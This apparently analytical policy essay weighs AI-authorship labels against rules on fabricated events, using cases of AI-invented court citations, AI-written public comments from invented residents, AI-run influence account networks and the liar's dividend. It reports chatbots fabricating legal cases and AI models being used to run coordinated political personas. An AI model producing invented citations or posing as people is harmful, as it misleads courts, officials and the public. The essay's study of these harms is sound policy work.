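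Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, points out that the orders have not stopped the fake citations. The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known database of these cases. It listed 712 court decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company. American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

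Those three figures add up to 582, or about two in five of the American cases. Most of the others presumably involved people without lawyers. Nobody can work out from these counts how often AI users file invented cases, because the number of filings written with AI's help is unknown. Judges and opponents have also become more alert, and Charlotin may have added some older decisions since December. But the total tripled in less than ten months, which better detection alone is unlikely to explain.

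Penalties have grown well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a court that ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay more than $55,000 toward the other side's fees. The court also referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended that it find the lawyer incompetent to practice. The library counts more than 220 federal cases in the first three months of 2026.

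Florida's new certificate on citations addresses the source of the harm, which is the bad citation. It applies equally whether a lawyer got the citation from AI or copied it from an old brief.

A notice that a lawyer used AI would be less useful to the judge, who would still have to look up every case. It will also become less informative as AI becomes part of ordinary legal research. If every lawyer uses AI, every filing will carry the notice, including those that someone has carefully checked. Even specialist research tools that consult a database before answering gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

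Disclosure is better justified for people who represent themselves, because the judge needs to know whether fluent writing reflects professional help. A compulsory certificate may also warn someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases. For that purpose, the form should state that filers must find and read each case before citing it.

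## Should rules target AI authorship, fabricated events or both?

Florida's certificate on court citations concerns whether a case exists, regardless of which tool found it. Someone could argue that disclosure rules in general should work this way.

1. Deception harms people mainly by giving them false beliefs that they act on.
2. Those beliefs usually concern what happened, not who wrote the account of it.
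3. People can fabricate events without AI.
4. An AI label does not tell people what is false.
5. Therefore fabrication should trigger a disclosure rule, and AI authorship should not.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that harm comes from acting on false beliefs is strong where money or safety is at stake. Arup's employee sent the transfers because of a false belief about an order, and Network Rail stopped trains because of a false report of damage. The claim is weaker for reputations, since the fake of Nancy Pelosi lowered opinions of her even though most viewers did not believe it. It is weakest in private life, where a widow who learns that a chatbot wrote her friend's condolences may feel wronged even if she does nothing differently.

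Nobody has counted whether harmful false beliefs usually concern events, so the evidence is indirect. AI labels barely changed how much written arguments shifted people's views on policy. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) similarly found that people's opinions shifted about as much whether they talked with a human or a bot. But purchases fell by almost 80% when a sales bot identified itself as a bot, and vaccine skeptics changed their views about half as much when they knew they were debating an AI. The premise that harmful false beliefs usually concern events therefore holds better for news and distant policy questions than for dealings in which people have a personal stake. It also leaves out false beliefs about motive, such as those of the doctors who read Wyeth's ghostwritten reviews.

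People can fabricate events without AI, but how much this matters depends on how often they do it. If AI made 95 of every 100 fabricated scenes, a rule about AI would cover nearly all of them. The fact-check counts suggest that AI's share is still far lower, though growing. Fabrication without AI therefore matters a lot today but may matter less in a few years.

The last premise is true of the literal wording of AI labels. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, observes that policymakers treat the method of manipulation as a stand-in for its meaning. Her example is a deepfake of Joe Biden cursing his opponents. If AI had supplied only a single profanity in the speech, viewers would still have got a false idea of his temperament. Viewers do draw conclusions about truth from AI labels, but in experiments the labels lowered belief in true posts as well as false ones.

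A notice that an event was fabricated would not always do much better, since about half of the people who were warned that a filmed confession was a deepfake still relied on it. Detailed rebuttals of conspiracy theories were much more effective.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need two further assumptions. One is that somebody can establish the fabrication in time. On X, users can propose Community Notes that correct a post, and a note appears once enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that the median wait for a first proposed note on misleading videos was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for the comparison group. Raters agreed about at least one note on 36% of the AI videos and about 30% of the others.

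The other assumption is that people required to disclose will do so. A liar would have to confess to comply, so the people most likely to comply are those, such as satirists, whose work still succeeds when readers know it is invented. Fabrication is therefore a better trigger for a ban, a lawsuit or a duty on platforms than for a label the fabricator has to add.

### What rules on authorship do better

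A company that supplies AI software can mark a picture as AI-made as soon as the software makes it, without anyone having to wait 11 hours or decide whether there was a coup in France. India has adopted a rule of this kind for online intermediaries. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), since February 20, 2026 they have had to label "synthetically generated information" prominently, embed permanent markers of its origin and prevent people from removing them.

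Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make a similar case about networks of AI accounts. They want platforms to look for false origins and suspicious coordination instead of judging what the accounts say, so that no one becomes a "central arbiter of truth". They add that professional fact-checkers have been remarkably accurate and consistent. The difficulty is therefore more that many people do not want a government or a platform to have the power to judge truth than that nobody can judge it.

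Checking where content came from works well when the supplier cooperates but badly against a determined forger. Taking a screenshot can remove the record that AI was used, and even professional fact-checkers often cannot tell whether someone used it.

Sometimes the audience's false belief is about authorship itself. Testimony has value because it comes from a witness, and software has witnessed nothing. Someone who joins a pen-pal service wants to write to a person. Suppose a bot on the service replies kindly to a lonely man for a year and never invents an event. A rule against fabricated events might not cover this unless a court counted the friendship as the event, yet the man would still be wrong about what he cared about most. Requiring the operator to identify the bot would address this case. It would not help a man whose pen pal was a team of paid writers, but keeping that requirement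 and adding a rule on impersonation would cover both cases.

### A thousand invented citizens

A town council asks residents whether to build a bypass. It receives 600 genuine letters, 200 for and 400 against. A developer then uses a chatbot to send 1,000 letters in favor, each signed by a different invented resident. If *s* is the number of genuine supporters, *o* the number of genuine opponents and *n* the number of invented supporters, the share of letters in favor is

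(*s* + *n*) / (*s* + *o* + *n*).

The invented letters raise the share from 33% (200/600) to 75% (1,200/1,600). The developer needed only 201 invented residents to create a majority.

Even if every argument in the letters is sound and none of the letters describes an event, the council overestimates how many people hold the view and how much thought lies behind it. If 1,000 residents independently guessed how much traffic the bypass would carry, their errors would partly cancel, and the typical error of the average would be about one thirty-second of a single resident's (1/√1,000). If one developer supplied all 1,000 guesses, the average would be no more accurate than a single guess.

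The table compares three ways in which the council might receive the same 1,000 letters.

| Who sent the 1,000 letters | Residents really in favor | Effect of a notice that AI wrote the letters |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with a chatbot and invented names | 200 | The council may think real residents used a chatbot |
| A developer with hired writers and invented names | 200 | No notice applies |
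| 1,000 residents who each approved a chatbot's draft | 1,200 | The council may wrongly ignore 1,000 real people |

The invented letters are fabricated events because the developer presents 1,000 residents as having written to the council when none did. If a chatbot wrote them, they also involve hidden AI authorship, but the count would be just as wrong if a person had written them. A notice that no resident sent the letter would correct the count however the developer produced it. A bot's admission that it was software acting for the developer would also correct the count, since councils do not count software as residents. A "Written with AI" label would not, because the council could still believe that a resident had sent the letter.

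Companies were faking public support before chatbots could write letters. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that public relations firms working for American telecom companies sent the FCC masses of comments in the names of fake and dead people, supporting the repeal of its net neutrality rules.

Real cases are often hard to assign to one row of the table. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against adding fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing to officials. Agenda items there usually draw a handful of comments. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a comment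 and three knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The consultant behind it said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to go to court to challenge bans or penalties on gas appliances. According to Canary Media, advocates asked state and local prosecutors to investigate possible fraud. California's 2018 bot law probably would not have helped, because the board's vote was neither a sale nor an election.

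A dispute in New Mexico shows that both sides of an argument can distort a count of public comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, describes the attorney general's review of 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data center. Between 10,000 and 10,600 were the same letter in favor, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, mostly against, came from 17 addresses. Several officials said they did not write or authorize comments sent in their names. The attorney general stressed that the figures did not show who was responsible or what they intended. An advocacy group's office could send many genuine comments from one address.

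The New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026) describes the state's new process, in which people get an immediate email when someone comments in their name and can report comments they did not authorize. This checks whether a person took part, regardless of who or what wrote the comment. An impostor could presumably get around it by entering their own email address.

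### Coordinated accounts

AI makes it much cheaper to run invented citizens who reply to people. Schroeder and colleagues use "AI swarm" for a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and work toward a shared goal. The accounts in a swarm vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Companies have already found cruder versions. Anthropic banned an operator who had used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook that pushed clients' political narratives. Claude also decided when each account should like, share or ignore other people's posts.

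OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators posed as Americans complaining that data centers were raising electricity bills. The operators posted their comments beside links to legitimate news stories, so a fact-checker who examined only the stories would have found nothing wrong.

False popularity can change opinions. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), researchers promoted certain opinions to participants without revealing their source. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases. Real campaigns may have much less effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian accounts of 2016 that detected no effect on opinions or turnout and found that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content.

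It isn't clear that revealing the bots would cancel their influence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of the participants whose network included a bot chose to follow it at least once, and 51% said afterward that they had interacted with a bot, so at least a fifth did both. Some of the 51% may have been guessing, because 22% of the control group said the same. Experiments with groups of robots have also had mixed results. According to the literature review in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one found that people did not conform to the robots' opinion and another found that they did.

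*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, argues that influence operations still need local networks, so future campaigns are more likely to mix people and AI than to be fully automated. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call one such mixture "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's app sends supporters an instruction, AI writes each of them a different post in their own style, and they publish it under their own names. The paper cites reporting that one such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

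These supporters exist and have chosen to post, as in the last row of the table, so nobody has invented a citizen. The AI Act's rule on chatbots would not apply either, because readers are dealing with a person. But readers don't know that one organization prompted all the posts. Kunst and colleagues propose treating the companies that run these apps like political action committees, which in the United States must report their funding and spending. They acknowledge the opposing view that such apps let ordinary people pool their influence, much as a union does. Lawmakers would have to explain why an app should report its activities when a charity that emails its members a model letter doesn't have to.

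### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. This excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about deepfakes.

Five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans tested whether politicians gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals are misinformation. When participants read about a scandal, the false claim raised support by roughly 0.2 standard deviations compared with no response. In one experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to about a third. When participants saw a video of the scandal, the claim raised support in only one of four comparisons.

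Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger benefit for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read a statement from the politician, who either called the video a deepfake or apologized. They rated the politician's leadership at a little over 4 out of 7 after the lie and about 3 after the apology. After the lie, they were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

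Comparing lying with apologizing exaggerates the benefit of lying, because an apology admits the offense. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so some of the gap may come from damage done by the apology. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points).

The excuse that a real recording is AI-made can also fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a tweet in which Ardol, a Sudanese public figure, used it to dismiss an authentic recording. Most of the people who discussed the claim rejected it, pointing to inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not imitate. That argument gets weaker as the technology improves.

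Either kind of rule could increase the liar's dividend. Under a rule on AI authorship, the main danger is a label on a real recording. If a photographer uses AI to remove a speck of dust from a picture of a politician taking a bribe, and software labels it "Made with AI", the politician can cite the label as proof that the picture is fake. A false deepfake warning made viewers much less likely to rely on the genuine confession video. Most participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues also thought that even occasional mislabeling would make people lose trust in the labels, and one of their focus groups worried that labels on historic photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust.

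Labels on AI images may make it slightly harder for politicians to dismiss real photographs as fake, because German Instagram users believed real photographs a little more when AI images nearby had labels. But a politician can still claim that an unlabelled photograph is a fake whose maker left the label off.

A rule against fabricated events lets politicians file complaints about videos of themselves. If platforms have to remove or label a fake as soon as its target reports it, a guilty politician can report a genuine video and get at least a temporary label. If somebody has to examine the evidence first, the same complaint can backfire by producing a finding that the video is real. How complaints are handled therefore matters more than whether the rule targets AI authorship or fabricated events. No experiment has compared the two kinds of rule, but automatic labels probably pose the greater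 risk, since they affect millions of pictures that mislead nobody and are applied before anyone checks the event.

### Matching the rule to the harm

A rule can combine the two targets in different ways. Recall the platform with 1,000 posts, half of them true, where AI images illustrate 50 true posts and 150 false ones. Suppose for simplicity that every false post reports an invented event and that enforcement is perfect.

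| What triggers a notice | False posts with a notice (of 500) | True posts with a notice (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| AI authorship | 150 | 50 |
| Fabrication | 500 | 0 |
| Both together | 150 | 0 |
| Either one | 500 | 50 |

A rule covering only posts that are both AI-made and false spares honest AI users but misses the 350 false posts made without AI. Many American election laws take roughly this approach. With separate rules, each with its own message, viewers could learn which posts were AI-made and which were false. But someone would have to check all 1,000 posts for fabricated events, whereas software could apply many of the AI labels.

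Labels suit some harms and are useless against others. The next table suggests a design for each of six situations.

| Situation | Harm | Trigger | Message | Who has the duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice orders a payment | Stolen money | Inventing an order or emergency to get money, with any tool | The bank warns the customer to call back on a known number | The thief; the bank for the warning | Ban |
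| A publisher shows a staged or AI-made riot as news | A false belief about a public event | Presenting the riot as real while knowing that it is not | "This riot did not happen" | The publisher; a large platform once it has good evidence | Liability for the publisher where free speech law permits; label by the platform |
| A sales bot passes as human | Customers cannot choose whether to deal with a machine | A customer could take the bot for a person | "You are talking to an AI" | The seller | Label |
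| A developer invents 1,000 citizens | Officials misjudge public opinion | Commenting in the name of someone who did not agree to it | The number of confirmed commenters | The developer; the agency for the count | Ban |
| A campaign's chatbot argues for a policy | People cannot allow for one-sided evidence | Instructing or training the chatbot to change opinions | Who runs it and what it is meant to make people think | The campaign | Label, open to audit |
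| A council publishes minutes that AI drafted and an officer checked | Little, if they are accurate | None | None | The council, for any errors | No label; correction of errors |

The thief and the developer face bans because they would gain nothing from an honest message. An officer has taken responsibility for the minutes, so they need no label, and a label might make residents doubt an accurate record.

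Disclosing intent suits the campaign's chatbot better than disclosing AI authorship or fabricated events, because users may already know that it is an AI and all its claims may be true. In the British experiment, disclosing the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its effect, while an AI label did not change it. Disclosing intent also suits cyborg propaganda, where readers need to know who organized the posts and why.

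AI makes this kind of disclosure easier to enforce in one respect, because a campaign's instructions to its chatbot are a written record, while an investigator can seldom prove what a human canvasser was trying to achieve. A company could avoid leaving that record by training a model to favor the company's views, and an auditor would then have to test the model's answers on many subjects.

Nearly all messages have some purpose, so a duty to disclose every purpose would bury the few that matter. A duty that applied only when someone pays for or instructs a system to change people's views would exempt most conversations, though it would still cover some harmless ones, such as those with a health service's chatbot that encourages people to stop smoking. Velez and colleagues concluded from their eight-week experiment that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect. If that is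 right, the first chatbots to regulate are those that argue at length, because their users can often tell that they are being persuaded but not who is behind it.
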